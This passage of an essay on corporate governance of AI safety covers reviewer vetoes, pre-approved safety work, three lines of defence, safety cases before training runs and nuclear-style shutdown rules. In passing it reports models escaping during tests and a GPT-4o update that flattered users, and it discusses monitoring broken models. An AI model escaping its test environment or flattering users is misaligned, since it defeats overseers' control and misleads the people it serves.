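The rule could also lead executives to pressure reviewers to withdraw an objection, because overriding it would require a statement that a court might one day read. That is roughly what happened at Thiokol. The company should therefore keep every version of the reviewers' advice and record who asked for changes.

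### Fast routes for low-risk changes and safety work

Reviewers tend to block too much if they get the blame for accidents and nobody counts the launches they delay. A company can limit this by letting them stop work only for defined, serious harms and give advice on everything else. It can also have someone check a sample of past stops every few months to see which turned out to be unnecessary.

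Low-risk changes can have their own approval route. Companies that run large computer systems often approve certain routine changes in advance, so an engineer who follows the agreed steps doesn't have to ask each time. As a made-up example, suppose a company makes 400 changes a year and each full review takes a reviewer two working days, or 800 days in total. If 320 of the changes need only automated tests and a check by one colleague, the reviewers could spend five days on each of the other 80 and still need only 400 days. This would also keep the review queue short.

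Under Google's guidance for engineers who keep its services running, the engineers and the product team agree beforehand how much failure they will accept over four weeks. If a service exceeds that limit, the team halts new releases until it recovers, except for urgent repairs and security fixes. Nobody has to argue for the halt at the time, because both sides accepted the limit before they knew whom it would affect. The limit works because website failures are easy to count, so a similar limit would suit leaks of private data or wrongly refused requests better than the risk that a model might help someone build a weapon.

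Safety teams could get advance approval for much of their work. A written list might let them run standard tests on any internal model, use a fixed amount of computing power, turn on filters they have already tested, and send specified kinds of results to named outside assessors. Work outside the list would still need permission. The list would also protect the company, because an employee who sent an assessor something that wasn't on it would find it hard to claim that the rules were unclear.

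### Three lines of defence

Jonas Schuett, an AI governance researcher, has proposed that AI companies adopt the three lines of defence model, which is common in banking. The first line is the research and product teams, which are responsible for the risks their work creates. The second line is risk and safety specialists, who advise and challenge those teams. The third line is internal audit, which checks whether the other two are doing their jobs and reports to the board instead of the chief executive.

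In a paper first published in 2023, Schuett argued that internal auditors could find weak practices, give directors a more accurate picture of the risks and offer whistleblowers someone to approach. Internal auditors don't usually approve launches. After OpenAI withdrew the update that had made GPT-4o flatter users, for example, auditors would have found out whether the testers' doubts had reached the person who approved the update, and what that person did about them, rather than judging whether the model flattered people too much.

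Schuett acknowledged that internal audit slows work down, that senior managers can capture it and that it depends on capable auditors. A British parliamentary commission concluded in 2013 that the three lines had given banks "a wholly misplaced sense of security". It found that the three lines had blurred responsibility, and that risk and audit staff lacked the status to challenge the people who made money.

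Product teams may stop looking for problems once a separate team has that job. For *Managing RAI Requires a Central Team*, MIT Sloan Management Review asked 12 experts whether one central function should manage responsible AI. Half agreed, but 11 of the 12 wanted some combination of a central team and responsibility in each business unit. One panellist, Belona Sonna, objected that a single circuit of control becomes a disadvantage when a project is complex.

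The article also warned that a central team with unclear decision rights "will have the responsibility but none of the authority". A team that must review every use of AI becomes a bottleneck, while one with a narrower remit misses risks elsewhere. These are opinions rather than measurements. A company can reduce the danger of careless product teams by keeping product leaders answerable for harm even after a reviewer has approved the launch, so that they can't use the approval as an excuse.

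### Signing a safety case before training

OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines use several of the parts described above and call for a safety case before each large reinforcement learning run. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as an argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. Requiring one puts the burden of proof on the people who want to go ahead, as Boisjoly said it should be.

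However, people can write a safety case for a system they already assume is safe. In 2006, a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. An official review by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors, and that the people who wrote it had treated it largely as paperwork. They assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades.

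The dissenting report in OpenAI's guidelines is a direct remedy for this habit. OpenAI also wants auditors to have enough access to check that the argument is sound. If someone later finds a problem that could invalidate the argument, such as a new security flaw, the company should start a prepared plan to pause all the affected training, even if it was already signed off.

Each senior reviewer can veto a run, which could block some sound ones. If three reviewers each approved 95% of sound runs and judged independently, all three would approve about 86%. In practice they would probably discuss the case and agree more often. Blocking 14% of sound runs might be acceptable for a few very large runs each year, but not for the thousands of small experiments that researchers need.

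A bigger weakness is that the reviewers may not be independent. If the head of research is also responsible for the run under review, their veto adds little. All the reviewers are senior employees, and it is unclear from the published descriptions whether the chief executive could override a veto. Including safety in leaders' performance reviews gives them a personal reason to care about it, but the effect depends on who conducts the reviews and whether leaders are marked down more for a delayed model than for a weak safety case.

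OpenAI called safety cases "an aspirational north star". It acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability. Engineers can test a valve against decades of records from similar valves, but there are no such records for a model more capable than any before it.

### Running AI companies like nuclear plants

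In his resignation essay in The Atlantic, David Robinson wrote that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error" (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards*, 2026). He argued that this approach makes failures inevitable, and that they become more damaging as models grow more capable. His evidence included the company's failure to stop its models from escaping during tests.

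The safety staffer who quit OpenAI wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear plants and busy airports, where layers of backup and slow, careful planning keep one person's mistake from becoming a disaster. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as writing, "AI companies don't know how – but other people do." The News International reported that he did not think regulation would be enough and also called for a new science of controlling autonomous AI. OpenAI replied that it was tightening the security of its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage.

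A shutdown rule used at US nuclear plants would suit an AI company. A plant's licence lists the equipment that must work while the reactor runs. If a backup pump fails, operators have a fixed time to repair it. If they miss the deadline, they must shut the reactor down or take other steps that the licence allows. Nobody has to prove that the broken pump will cause an accident. Similarly, an AI company could suspend models if engineers don't repair a broken monitoring system for them within four hours.

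Nuclear regulators, whose only job is safety, have also weakened such rules under pressure. In late 2001, staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission suspected cracks at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio and drafted an order to shut it down by the end of the year. The commission let the owner run the plant until mid-February. Workers then found that acid had eaten a hole almost through the reactor's steel lid. The commission's inspector general concluded that concern about the owner's costs had influenced the decision, and that the agency seemed to demand absolute proof of danger before it would close a plant, rather than requiring the owner to show that the plant was safe.

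Critics of nuclear regulation argue that it made new plants so slow and expensive to build that countries burned more coal, which kills far more people than nuclear power for each unit of electricity. A company that applied the same standard to every chatbot update would make a similar mistake. Robinson's comparison fits best where a single failure could be catastrophic, such as when training a model that could break out of its test environment.

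Competition is the other difficulty. NASA had no rival waiting to launch a shuttle, and the regulators of US banks and nuclear plants also supervise their domestic competitors. When the law requires a review of everyone, a rival can't easily win customers by skipping it. Common rules don't remove the pressure entirely, though. Boeing developed the 737 MAX in a hurry to match a new Airbus.

*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes OpenAI's proposal that developers agree on a series of capability limits and show that their safeguards are adequate before exceeding each one. OpenAI argued that a company that holds back alone can lose ground to competitors. It wanted the first check to cover how well people can monitor a model, but did not specify the exact threshold or how a developer would pass.

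A company can give its safety staff the power to stop a launch without waiting for such an agreement. Most of the measures involved, such as access to test records, written reasons for overrides and advance approval for safety work, would delay a launch by hours at most. Competition from faster rivals is a much stronger reason to avoid a three-month review than to avoid these measures.
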